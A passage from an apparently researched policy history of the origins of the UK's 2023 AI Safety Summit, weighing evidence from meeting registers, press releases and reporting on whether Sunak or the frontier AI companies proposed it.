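| 24 May | DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI | Risks and opportunities of frontier AI |
| 26 May | Alphabet, Google UK and Ireland | Britain's strengths in technology, the white paper, guardrails and Google's investments |
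| 12 June | Google DeepMind, the Canadian developer Cohere and 30 others | Informal dinner for London Tech Week |

The February entry is about applications, with no mention of risk. A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text. OpenAI released GPT-4, which can interpret images, a month after the February meeting, so Sunak may have seen GPT-4 before the public did. When he met DeepMind on 24 April, the recorded subject included risks. He and Donelan announced the Taskforce's first funding the same day.

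By late April the pause letter and Hogarth's essay were already out, but Altman had not yet testified to the Senate and the extinction statement was five weeks away. So if the companies did persuade Sunak to take the dangers seriously, they may have begun in private before they said much in public. It is equally possible that he had read the newspapers, or listened to his own advisers, and raised the matter with DeepMind himself, and a one-line entry is not enough to tell which happened.

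Other ministers also met the companies. According to DSIT, Donelan met DeepMind on 26 April and Anthropic on 27 April, both times "to discuss AI". Each of the three companies had therefore met either Sunak or his technology secretary before 24 May. Smith met Amodei on 14 June.

Pichai met Sunak on 26 May at the government's economic campus in Darlington. UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) reports that they discussed growth in the technology industry, balancing guardrails against innovation, and possible industry and international collaboration on safe AI, and that they agreed to stay in touch. It does not mention existential threats, the Taskforce or a summit. The two men may not have discussed these, or Downing Street may have seen no need to repeat them two days after the joint statement. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had been represented at two meetings with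 the prime minister in three days.

Smaller developers met the technology secretary rather than Sunak. Smith and her junior minister, Jonathan Berry, held a roundtable on 1 June with fifteen firms, including Stability AI, Hugging Face and the chip designer Graphcore, according to DSIT. The UK Government's *Technology Secretary holds roundtable with leading AI innovators*, which appears to be the press release for the event, reports that Smith asked her guests at Downing Street how Britain could lead in tackling AI risks.

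Sunak also discussed the future of AI in Britain with the venture capital firm Greylock Partners on 4 April, and a week later he met Andreessen Horowitz to discuss its investment in the country. His register lists Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, only through its British arm, which was one of twenty organisations at a business event on 24 April.

### What the registers leave out

The entries usually name an organisation but not the people who came, and they do not show who asked for a meeting, how long it lasted or what anyone said. Smith, for example, met Entrepreneur First "to discuss AI" on 22 May, two days before the Downing Street meeting. Matt Clifford, Sunak's interim adviser on the Taskforce, co-founded the firm, but the entry does not show whether he attended.

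They are also incomplete. The register has no entry for Smith at the 24 May meeting, although the joint statement lists her as present. This looks more like carelessness than concealment, because the same file, which covers April to June, dates one of her meetings to July and has a leftover reminder, "come back to for list", beside another.

A larger gap in the registers is their limited coverage of advisers and civil servants. Special advisers, the political appointees who work most closely with ministers, have their own registers, but these list only meetings with senior media figures, as in the environment department's file, Defra (2023). The health department's file, DHSC (2023), lists civil servants' meetings only for permanent secretaries, who run departments. If Downing Street followed the same practice, a company could have discussed a summit with Booth-Smith or a mid-ranking official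 several times that spring without those discussions appearing in the registers. The registers would also omit messages and most phone calls.

Freedom-of-information requests can fill some of these gaps. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) describes documents released through such requests. They show that Anthropic requested a meeting with Sunak's successor as prime minister, Keir Starmer, and Starmer's technology secretary, Peter Kyle. They also show that Amodei and Kyle discussed that year's AI summit in Paris and the direction of future summits. A similar release for May 2023 could show who asked for Sunak's meeting, and perhaps whether anyone there proposed a summit, but none appears to be public.

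## Advisers and researchers outside the three companies

In the spring of 2023, ministers were also hearing about the dangers of AI from people outside the three companies. Sunak had his own adviser on foundation models, and think tanks and academics had been sending the government papers on the subject, in some cases for years. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June and must have decided to hold it somewhat earlier, so only what reached the government before that decision can have contributed to it. Several contacts that people often cite as proof of outside influence happened too late to have done so.

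### Concern inside government before 2023

The idea that AI might threaten humanity reached Downing Street well before ChatGPT. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2019 speech to the United Nations in which Boris Johnson, then prime minister, wondered whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". No policy followed directly. The National AI Strategy of 2021, published eighteen months before the white paper, dealt mostly with bias, transparency and jobs, but a section at the end proposed future work on potentially catastrophic risks.

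No published document identifies a civil servant who suggested a summit. Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff, attended the May meeting, but his advice to Sunak is not public. Unlike think tanks, civil servants generally don't publish their advice, so the available evidence probably overstates the outsiders' importance.

Pressure also came from Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones, whose committee had proposed a London summit in 2018, dismissed the white paper as "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators to follow ethical principles". He objected to weak domestic rules, which a summit would not have fixed.

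### Matt Clifford

Among the outsiders, Clifford had the best access to Sunak. He runs Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies and finds them investors. TIME describes him as on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI firms. Through his work on the Taskforce, he was advising Sunak during the weeks when Sunak must have made up his mind.

According to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), Clifford told TalkTV on 5 June, two days before the announcement, that people could already use AI to create "new recipes for bio weapons" or launch large cyberattacks. He said that in two years' time such threats could kill many people, though not everyone. Asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he replied, "I think it is not zero." He wanted both global and national regulation. According to IET's *AI advances could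 put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns*, Clifford later said that headlines about AI killing many humans within two years did not reflect his views.

The interview is good evidence that Clifford, one of Sunak's advisers, favoured international action before the summit was made public, but much weaker evidence that he proposed the summit. Sunak had probably decided to hold it by then, and Clifford may have been preparing people for the announcement. Clifford was also discussing the extinction statement, which the three chief executives had signed, so the companies' warning had helped to shape the interview.

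A week after Bletchley, Clifford gave MPs the case for acting quickly, in evidence recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. He expected developers to release models in 2024 that had received 10 to 100 times as much investment. More investment tended to produce more capable models, but neither governments nor developers could tell in advance what a new model could do, and almost anyone would be able to use it.

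Clifford attributed this argument to Sunak and did not mention his own part in it. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he similarly attributed much of what happened in 2023 to the prime minister's belief that there was little time to act and that Britain was small and nimble enough to do so. Advisers usually give their boss the credit, so this doesn't prove much. He also said in the interview that having DeepMind in Britain had been "very significant", partly because it gave politicians access to Demis Hassabis and his team. This is more revealing, because it shows that Sunak's own adviser counted contact with one of the three companies among the reasons Britain had moved early.

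Clifford is better known for his later role in preparing the summit. On 10 August the government announced that he and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, would lead the preparations, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert and diplomat to spearhead AI summit* (2023). Clifford told ChinaTalk that he worked on the summit for ten weeks, followed by a two-week handover. His negotiations helped determine what it achieved, but they came too late to influence Sunak's decision to call it.

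### Ian Hogarth and the academics

Hogarth had no government post when Sunak announced the summit. The UK government named him chair of the Taskforce eleven days later, on 18 June. Before that, he could have influenced ministers through his essay, his signature on the pause letter or private conversations, though there is no public record of such conversations. His appointment mostly shows what ministers wanted once they had committed to a summit. They chose a man who had publicly urged the industry to slow down, rather than someone mainly interested in the adoption of AI in public services, which was half of the Taskforce's original purpose.

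Hogarth also had financial ties to the industry. To manage conflicts of interest, he agreed to measures that included selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. This was sensible, and it also shows how few people with the relevant expertise had no financial stake in AI.

Geoffrey Hinton has the best-documented access of the academics. He met two ministers in May, early enough to have made a difference. The registers do not show what he asked for, if anything, but he could have made ministers more worried about AI.

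There is less evidence that the other two prominent academics, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, played a part. Russell had made the case for concern to a British audience in the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures, and both men had signed the pause letter. The public record does not show either of them suggesting a summit to Sunak. Bengio's main work for the British government began at Bletchley, where the participating countries agreed that he would chair a report on the state of the science. Ministers did not adopt the pause that the two men had called for, so any influence they had on policy that spring came from making the danger seem credible.

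### What the think tanks sent, and when

Three policy organisations feature regularly in accounts of the summit's origins. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that works on extreme risks, including pandemics and AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation that began at Oxford University. The Tony Blair Institute, run by the former Labour prime minister, advises governments around the world. The table shows when they made their main contributions on AI relative to the announcement. The dates for CLTR's earlier papers come from its *Our Work*.

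| Date | Source | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | CLTR | *Future Proof*, a report on resilience to extreme risks |
| August 2022 | CLTR | Evidence to a government review of computing capacity |
| September 2022 | CLTR | A set of AI policy proposals |
| November 2022 | CLTR | Evidence to MPs studying the governance of AI |
| February 2023 | Tony Blair Institute | A report on science and innovation |
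| **7 June 2023** | **Sunak** | **Announcement of the summit** |
| 13 June 2023 | Tony Blair Institute | A report on AI |
| July 2023 | GovAI, CLTR and others | A paper on regulating frontier AI |
| August 2023 | CLTR and the Alan Turing Institute | A briefing paper on AI risks for British policymakers |

CLTR has the best claim to early influence. Its submission on computing power is probably the one that officials cited in the white paper for the idea of tracking it. If so, a think tank's suggestion reached government policy, or at least a consultation question, before the three chief executives met Sunak. But the suggestion concerned monitoring companies in Britain, which a government can do without a summit.

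The Tony Blair Institute's report on AI came out six days after the summit was announced. In *A New National Purpose*, Blair and Hague (2023) proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test safe AI, which they hoped would become the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator. They also wanted Britain, the United States and other allies to push for a United Nations framework on urgent safeguards. William Hague is a former leader of Sunak's party, and the institute could easily have shown Downing Street a draft before the announcement, but there is no evidence that it did, and a summit is not among the report's main recommendations. The institute's February report was early enough to have influenced the decision, but it was about making Britain more innovative.

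The July material also came too late to have led Sunak to hold a summit. Think tanks gave a briefing on frontier regulation that month, and researchers from GovAI, CLTR and elsewhere published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper argued that dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and that it is hard to stop people misusing a model after release or to stop the capabilities from spreading. It discussed licences for developers and proposed an initial set of safety standards. The paper and the August guide by Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) may have affected how officials planned the summit, but they could not have affected the decision to hold it. CLTR's seat at Bletchley also came after that decision. Jess Whittlestone, its head of AI policy, attended the first day, according to CLTR's *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events*.

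GovAI's advice is harder to date. In its *Annual Report 2023*, which also covers early 2024, GovAI reports that it wrote a number of memos for British policymakers and lent staff to the technology department. Some of those memos could have arrived before June. GovAI says it was "exceptionally well-positioned to contribute" to the summit and the AI Safety Institute, but it doesn't claim to have suggested either. Ritchie and his co-authors, who wrote their history for GovAI, trace the idea of a summit to the chief executives and, before them, the House of Lords. An organisation looking for donors would have good reason to mention that it had proposed the summit, so GovAI's silence is decent evidence that the proposal came from elsewhere.

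### The Politico investigation and the charge of capture

*How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, a September 2023 Politico article by Laurie Clarke, reported financial and personal links between the people influencing Sunak's AI policy and the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to work out how money and effort can do the most good, and many believe that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best answers. The movement's largest funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

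According to its accounts, GovAI drew on $4.2 million in donations in 2023. Open Philanthropy was its largest funder to date, and a new grant from it was due to cover most of GovAI's costs for the following two years. GovAI also operated under the legal umbrella of Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of the effective altruism movement.

In Clarke's article, Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, and Andrea Miotti, who worked on policy at the AI start-up Conjecture, both warn about regulatory capture. They share this concern even though they view existential risk differently. Aitken has argued that talk of existential risk distracts from harm AI is already doing, whereas Miotti takes the risk of extinction seriously and has campaigned for far tighter limits on AI development. The article also includes responses from the government, Open Philanthropy and Haydn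 Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who works on existential risk.

Other critics made cruder or narrower versions of the complaint. spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) claimed that "weirdos" funded by Silicon Valley billionaires had "captured Westminster". This accused a movement, rather than the firms the government was supposed to regulate, of capturing the government. The investor Nathan Benaich, who wrote the State of AI Report with Hogarth, was more measured. In his notes for a panel that June, published as Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain*, he complained that people with extinction fears and big technology companies had taken over the conversation. He accepted that many company employees were sincere, but thought it was obvious why firms competing with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, would favour government licences.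 He also objected that nobody had shown how current systems would lead to a "God-like AI", a phrase Hogarth had made famous.

The policy only partly fits the critics' charge. If companies wanted licences to keep competitors out, Sunak did not introduce any. The main British politician asking for licences that week was Lucy Powell of the opposition Labour Party, who compared AI with medicines and nuclear power. Sunak's government had no plans for binding rules on AI developers, which suited the companies, but ministers had preferred light regulation since 2018, long before Whitehall paid much attention to effective altruists. The critics have a stronger case about whose advice ministers sought, because people whose main concern was biased hiring software had no equivalent of the meeting on 24 May.

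### How separate the two routes were

The companies and the outside advisers shared funders. Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for much of GovAI's work, and Jaan Tallinn had both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn had also been an early investor in DeepMind and helped to set up the organisation behind the pause letter. Staff also moved from GovAI to the companies. Its head of partnerships left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president, and GovAI's research manager later joined Anthropic too. Former GovAI fellows have gone to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while others have gone to the AI Safety Institute and the AI Now Institute, a fierce critic of the industry.

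Researchers inside and outside the companies also wrote papers together. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which came out the same week as the Downing Street meeting, had authors from all three companies, GovAI and CLTR, as well as Bengio. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind co-wrote the July paper on frontier regulation. An official who checked a company's claims with a think tank might well have been hearing from two co-authors.

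The two groups agreed, but it is more plausible that they took their concern from a common source than that the companies had persuaded the researchers. GovAI dates its work to 2016, the main arguments are older still, and several of the companies' founders had absorbed those arguments before they built anything powerful. On this account, the companies later gave the concern money, prominence and examples. When Clifford visited Beijing before the summit, he noticed that Chinese researchers shared the vocabulary too, and divided up the risks much as a post on an effective altruist forum would. He said he did not know how much of that was influence.

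The think tanks were therefore more independent in their ideas than in their funding or staff. Clifford's independence is harder to judge, because his case for urgency rested on how much developers were spending and what they expected to release, and most of that information came from the industry. Blair and Hague wrote that most expertise in advanced AI lay inside the leading companies, and that industry figures had "privately warned of major risks" while the government had failed to see what was coming through its own channels. In 2023 an adviser could judge the danger for himself, but he depended on the companies for much of the evidence.

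This makes it harder to assign credit or blame for the summit. If Clifford persuaded Sunak by repeating what the chief executives had told him, they had more influence than their recorded meetings suggest. If he was drawing on a decade of academic argument, the researchers and the donors who paid them share the credit for the summit, or the blame if it was a distraction.

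## How the summit was decided and announced

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, but no document published so far records when he decided to hold it or who suggested it. According to two accounts of the 24 May Downing Street meeting, both published in 2025, a summit was discussed before June, but the accounts differ on whose idea it was. Government releases and press reports from the time can't settle this, but they show that Sunak already wanted a leading international role on AI before he met the three chief executives.

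### From "guardrails" to a summit

On 18 May, six days before that meeting, Sunak promised "guardrails" for AI and said that British regulation had to evolve alongside the technology, according to LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023). LBC's report mentioned threats to jobs and from disinformation, but not extinction. The telecoms company BT had just said it would cut up to 55,000 jobs by the end of the decade, partly by moving to AI and automation. The joint statement of 24 May also used the word "guardrails", so at least that part of it was a position Sunak already held before the meeting.

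He spent the following weekend in Hiroshima with the other G7 leaders. On 26 May, two days after he met the chief executives, the Guardian reported that he was pressing allies for an international agreement on AI. He had probably begun before 24 May, because it usually takes more than two days to organise a diplomatic push and for the press to hear of it, and he had just met most of the allies concerned in Hiroshima. The report described a push for an agreement rather than a summit, though governments generally have to meet to negotiate an agreement.

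*Is the UK's approach to AI regulation evolving*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, noted reports that Sunak was increasingly worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Domestic policy showed little sign of this concern. On 31 May, the day after the extinction statement came out, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still described the government as "keenly light touch". This was accurate about domestic law, which the summit did not change. Calling a conference let Sunak respond to a warning about human extinction without legislating, which may have been part of its appeal.

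By early June the press expected Sunak to raise AI in Washington. Research Live's *Sunak wants Britain to lead international AI regulation* reported that he wanted Britain to play a pivotal role in drawing up global rules, and that ministers who had recently praised AI's benefits were now showing concern about an existential threat. According to Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK*, he also hoped to establish a global AI watchdog in London.

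It is plausible that Sunak wanted an international agreement and a regulator, and that the summit was the part he could announce on his own, since a regulator would need other countries to accept its authority. If so, nobody had to propose the summit as a separate idea. This is a guess from the order of events, and no official has described the decision in those terms.

### Who proposed it

The case that the companies suggested the summit comes from the 2025 history of British AI regulation by Ritchie and colleagues. They write that the three chief executives met Sunak in May, discussed the severity of existential risk, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI governance. In the same sentence they draw a comparison with a 2018 House of Lords proposal. That comparison appears to be their own, and nothing suggests that Altman, Amodei or Hassabis had read the Lords' report.

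The historians were not at the meeting, and their only citation for the sentence is a 2024 Politico article by Vincent Manancourt, "Inside Britain's plan to save the world from runaway AI". The citation comes at the end of a long sentence containing several claims, so the article may not support all of them. Their account of the argument for a summit is therefore at best a second-hand report of what somebody told a journalist a year or so after the meeting. Still, the claim is specific, and the historians are careful and had no obvious reason to invent it.

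In TIME's version, Sunak invited the chief executives to the first AI Safety Summit, "which the U.K. was planning to host that November". Billy Perrigo cites his two unnamed sources only for the story about the declaration, so his source for the invitation is unclear.

Perrigo's word "November" is a reason for doubt. The government's June announcement promised a summit only "this autumn", and Inquirer's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), a Reuters report, noted that officials had given no date. The government named November in a release of 24 August, which Bletchley Park (2023) republished. Perrigo was much more likely describing the summit as it turned out than reporting a month that Downing Street had chosen by 24 May and kept quiet about for three months. If "that November" is hindsight, "was planning to host" might be as well. Sunak could have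 told his guests that he was thinking of getting governments together in the autumn and hoped they would come too, and a writer looking back from 2025 would naturally call that an invitation to the summit.

The historians make the same kind of mistake. Ritchie and colleagues write that Sunak announced in June that the summit would take place at Bletchley Park in November, but the June release named neither the place nor the month. The error is minor, but it shows that both accounts include later knowledge in their descriptions of earlier events, and the dispute about who spoke first depends on that kind of detail.

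In October 2025 ACOBA, the appointments committee, published a letter about Sunak's post at Microsoft, with a list of his meetings supplied by the Cabinet Office. According to the list, he met OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind together on 24 April 2023, a month before the famous meeting, to discuss frontier AI and Britain's role in its development. If the list is right, the companies had a private chance to suggest a summit well before Sunak's diplomacy became visible.

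The listed meeting with Anthropic probably did not happen. The prime minister's register lists only DeepMind on that date, with almost the same description. ACOBA's letter about Sunak's Anthropic post records that he met the company only once, at the roundtable in May, and both he and the Cabinet Office confirmed that he never had a one-to-one meeting with it. The Microsoft letter is also inconsistent about where Sunak announced a £2.5 billion Microsoft investment, placing the announcement at the AI Safety Summit in one passage and at the Global Investment Summit in another. Most likely, someone compiling the list merged two entries.

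The historians' account and TIME's can both be true. The chief executives could have said that Britain was a good place to bring governments together, and Sunak could have replied that he was already planning to and would like them there. Or Sunak could have raised the plan first, and his visitors could have told him why it was a good one. The phrase "arguing that the UK could lead" a summit fits either conversation. The accounts conflict only if the historians' version is taken to mean that the companies originated the idea, which the historians do not claim.

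If the plan for a summit came before the 24 May meeting, the three men can't have created it there, but they could still have strengthened it. A summit about frontier AI would have looked foolish without the companies that build it, so knowing that all three would come may have let Sunak go ahead. That would be cooperation rather than advocacy, even if it took place in the same conversation. OpenAI or DeepMind could also have suggested a summit earlier, since OpenAI had met Sunak in February and DeepMind had met him in April.

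If the companies suggested the summit first, the government went from suggestion to announcement in exactly two weeks. That is quick but possible, since by 7 June it had no date, venue or guest list to announce. If it had been planning since early May, it would probably have had more to announce, although governments often hold such details back.

Sunak seems more likely to have gone into the meeting already wanting to convene other governments in some form, with the companies encouraging him, than to have got the idea from them. The main reason to think so is that the diplomacy seems to have started before the meeting. But the evidence is thin, and one email from the middle of May could overturn this conclusion.

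### The announcement of 7 June

The UK government announced the summit in a press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. The release is dated Wednesday 7 June but describes Sunak's Thursday meeting at the White House as happening "today", so officials presumably wrote it for Thursday's newspapers. The government promised that key countries, leading technology companies and researchers would "agree safety measures to evaluate and monitor" the most significant risks from AI. The stated scope, "the risks of AI, including frontier systems", was wider than the one the government later adopted.

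The government's first reason was that AI was developing so fast that it needed "agile leadership". It said Britain had a global duty to see that people developed and adopted the technology safely. The next paragraph of the release said that dozens of leading experts had warned the previous week that AI could endanger humanity in ways similar to pandemics or nuclear weapons. This was clearly the extinction statement, though the release did not name it. The release also did not mention that the heads of the three companies had signed the statement, so a reader who had missed the news would have thought the warning came from independent scientists.

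The release features the statement prominently, but the statement may not have caused the summit, since Sunak may already have decided to hold one when it came out. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote on the day of the announcement that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. Dragos Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, told a reporter that autumn that Sunak had begun sounding the alarm in earnest only after the pause letter in March, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel" (ITPro Today, *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit*, 2023). Tudorache was defending a rival approach to regulation and had no inside knowledge of Downing Street, but March fits the register of Sunak's meetings better, since the risks of frontier AI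 were on the agenda with DeepMind by 24 April.

The government's remaining reasons for hosting the summit were about Britain. It ranked the country third in the world for AI, behind the United States and China, and said the sector was worth £3.7 billion a year and provided 50,000 jobs. It said Brexit was an advantage because it let Britain act more quickly. Much of the release was unrelated to safety. Palantir, an American data company, was making Britain its European headquarters for AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices. There was funding for more students to cross the Atlantic, with the number of Marshall scholarships rising by a quarter to 50 a year. Sunak had promised growth, and the summit was also a way to advertise Britain to investors.

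The UK government was vague about where the idea for the summit came from. Its press release said Sunak had discussed "this issue" in recent weeks with businesspeople and world leaders, including every member of the G7. The release then mentions his meeting with the three chief executives and a roundtable that the technology secretary had held with other AI firms. It presents all of them as people Sunak had consulted and doesn't credit any of them with the proposal. A government that wanted to look like a leader would have written the release this way no matter who had the idea.

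Five company executives supplied quotations. They are the earliest dated statements about the summit from anyone in the industry.

| Who | Company | What he said about the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | It would play "a critical role" in bringing government, industry, academia and civil society together, and the company looked forward to helping |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Commended Sunak for "bringing the world together to find answers" |
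| Hugh Milward | Microsoft UK | AI would need the kind of multilateral agreement that Sunak was proposing |
| Marc Warner | Faculty | Britain was perfectly placed to provide technological leadership and foster international collaboration |
| Alexander Karp | Palantir | Nothing directly; he praised London as a base for AI work |

The release does not quote Sam Altman. He may have been travelling or slow to approve a quotation, so his absence does not necessarily mean he was hostile. OpenAI still had some indirect representation. Microsoft was its largest investor, and the release mentions that OpenAI had appointed Faculty, a British AI company, as its technical integration partner.

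The quotations show that Google DeepMind and Anthropic knew about the summit before the public did. This is consistent with TIME's account of an invitation on 24 May, but also with a phone call on 5 June. Neither Hassabis nor Amodei claimed any part in the idea, and Amodei credited Sunak, but such courtesy is ordinary in a Downing Street press release and is weak evidence of who had the idea. By then the companies were cooperating with a decision the government had already made. Hassabis, for example, offered to help make the summit a success.

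The Council on Foreign Relations' *UK AI Summit* noted that Sunak was already facing criticism for announcing the summit with statements from technology chief executives alone, and for a plan that seemed to sideline academics and civil society. The criticism was fair, since the UK government included a statement from a Palantir executive who did not mention the summit, but none from an academic, campaigner or foreign minister.

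The absence of a foreign minister matters as much as the absence of academics. The release said that "key countries" would attend but did not name any. On the United States, it said that Sunak and President Joe Biden would take "a coordinated approach to the opportunities and challenges of emerging tech". This was a prediction about a conversation that had not yet happened, and it did not commit the United States to anything, including attendance. Two of the three companies were American, and so were most of the strongest models. Sunak had announced a global summit with the support of several of the firms it would discuss, before any other government had publicly agreed to take part.

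### The talks with Biden

Sunak arrived in Washington in a weak position. Bloomberg reported critics' view that leaving the EU had reduced Britain's influence over AI rules, as it had over trade. The month before, American and European officials had met in Sweden to discuss AI safeguards without inviting Britain. AI was also only one of the topics on the agenda. LBC's *Sunak announces UK will host AI summit ahead of talks with Biden* listed economic cooperation and support for Ukraine as others, and said Sunak might also lobby for his defence secretary, Ben Wallace, to become head of NATO.

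Announcing the summit the day before the talks was sensible in that position. It meant that Biden was responding to an existing British initiative, which would have been quite rude to dismiss while standing next to his guest. The tactic would also explain why the release contained so few details. Sunak may simply have wanted something to announce, as prime ministers do when they travel with the press.

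After the talks on 8 June, Sunak told reporters in the East Room that the two countries were the world's "foremost democratic AI powers" and that he and Biden had agreed "to work together on AI safety", ITPro Today later reported. Biden was warmer than the release had suggested. He told Sunak that he looked to him to lead the effort, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023).

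The value of Biden's support is debatable. Sanchez-Graells thought that Sunak had had limited success in persuading the Americans to give Britain a leading role, but he wrote on 7 June, before the two leaders had talked. Biden's words gave the summit political support and made it easier for other governments to take it seriously, but they did not include a promise about who would attend. According to Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Vice President Kamala Harris confirmed her attendance only on 26 October, less than a week before the summit opened.

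Sunak still wanted more than a summit. On 12 June he opened London Tech Week with a speech calling for Britain to be both the intellectual and the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, which Alliance News took as a pitch to host a global regulator. Washington had encouraged the idea of a summit, but there was still no sign of a regulator.

### What the participants have said since

Sunak's supporters credit him with the summit. In the Microsoft letter, ACOBA records the Cabinet Office's view that he was "the main driving force" for it, and in the Anthropic letter ACOBA uses nearly the same phrase without attributing it to anyone. Sunak's adviser Matt Clifford has also credited the prime minister's sense of urgency. This is decent evidence that the summit happened because Sunak pushed for it inside government. It doesn't show who suggested the summit, because a prime minister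 can push for somebody else's idea. ACOBA was also examining whether his past decisions created a conflict of interest, not how the summit came about.

Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, gave a more revealing explanation in October 2023. He told a reporter, in an article carried by ITPro Today, that Sunak had chosen to focus on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7. On this account, Sunak chose the subject partly because it filled a gap. The G7 was drafting a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies and the EU was writing a law, but nobody else had taken on extreme risks. White had an interest in making the choice sound orderly, and he was speaking months later, when critics were attacking the focus on doom. But his explanation is useful because it shows that the government could have chosen the topic simply because it was available,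 without anyone having persuaded Sunak that extinction was likely.

Gill, of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, suggested that Sunak might have seen AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. Sunak had perhaps less than a year left in office, which could explain why he called an international summit before his domestic policy was clear. Gill also thought that Sunak should "be taken at his word" that the subject mattered, since a summit on AI safety was hardly going to win votes. Sunak could have had both motives without a chief executive persuading him of either.

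There is more evidence about Hassabis than about the other two chief executives. He defended the summit's focus that October, telling the same reporter that "you don't want to wait till the eve of AGI" to discuss its risks. New Statesman (2026) reports that he briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI was an existential threat. The briefing could have taken place at the April meeting, at the May meeting, or in a conversation that no register records. The report supports the view that Sunak learned about the danger partly from the head of a company building the technology, but it is not evidence that Hassabis proposed a summit. The magazine also describes him telling ministers about a much more optimistic future, in which language models brought economic growth and took over civil servants' paperwork.

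All these witnesses have interests, and Sunak's have become more complicated. In October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) cleared him for a paid, part-time advisory post at Microsoft, in addition to the one at Anthropic. The committee's index, *Sunak, Rishi, Prime Minister, ACOBA advice*, shows that the Microsoft role became public later that month. Anthropic was one of the three companies Sunak had met on 24 May. Microsoft was the largest investor in another, OpenAI, and had put more than $13 billion into it by October 2025.

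He told ACOBA that he would give his pay from both jobs to the Richmond Project, a charity he had founded with his wife, and that he would not advise on British policy. ACOBA barred him from lobbying the government for either company, initiating any contact with it on their behalf, or advising on bids or contracts relating to its work. Those restrictions ran out in July 2026, two years after he left office. ACOBA also barred him from using privileged information, with no end date.

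ACOBA found no sign that Sunak had made decisions in office in the hope of either job. Anthropic approached him only after he had stepped down as Leader of the Opposition, more than a year after the summit was announced, so it is implausible that the jobs were a reward for the summit. They matter more for how he might describe its origins now. He has two reasons to present the plan as his own. A former prime minister naturally wants credit for his best-known initiative, and an adviser to Anthropic has little reason to suggest that its chief executive talked him into it.

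Liam Booth-Smith, who also joined Anthropic, told ACOBA that he had only observed the May meeting, did not speak, and had no other contact with the company while in government. He had applied for an advertised post. He sat through the whole conversation, so he could probably say who first mentioned a summit.

The companies' interests are harder to infer. In the summer of 2023 they might have enjoyed the credit for a summit, but once critics began to accuse them of capturing British policy, they had a good reason to let Sunak take it. Most of the people in government and industry who know what happened would therefore now be more comfortable if the idea had been his. That is a reason to discount TIME's version a little, and to take the historians' claim somewhat more seriously than its single citation would justify. It isn't enough to reverse the order of events, because the reports of Sunak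 lobbying his allies date from May 2023, before there was a summit to take credit for.

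## From the announcement to Bletchley Park

Once Sunak had announced the summit on 7 June 2023, nobody had to persuade him to hold it. He now needed the heads of the leading AI companies to attend, and British officials needed access to the companies' advanced models if they were going to test them for themselves. Attending and providing access would be forms of cooperation. The companies may also have influenced the summit's focus, which would be closer to advocacy, but the evidence for that is mixed.

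### "Early or priority access"

In his speech opening London Tech Week on 12 June, Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" (Sunak, 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). He wanted the access to help officials build better evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. TIME reports that the three companies' chief executives agreed to this on 24 May, which would mean they made the promise before the summit was announced, but no document from May confirms the agreement.

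In the same speech, Sunak counted the Taskforce's entire £100 million, which ministers had justified in April mainly on economic grounds, as spending on AI safety. He said no other government was dedicating as much. Tech Monitor reported more cautiously that some of the money for safety research would come from the Taskforce. In September, ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, and by the end of October it was building a research team to evaluate risks from the most advanced models.

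The change of role made the companies' help essential. The body could have bought a subscription to get chatbots into hospitals, but it needed the developer's permission to look for dangers in a model before it went on sale.

"Early or priority access" did not commit the companies to much. "Early" suggests access before release, "priority" might mean only being among the first to get access afterwards, and the "or" allowed either. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. According to TIME, the government had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the agreement meant.

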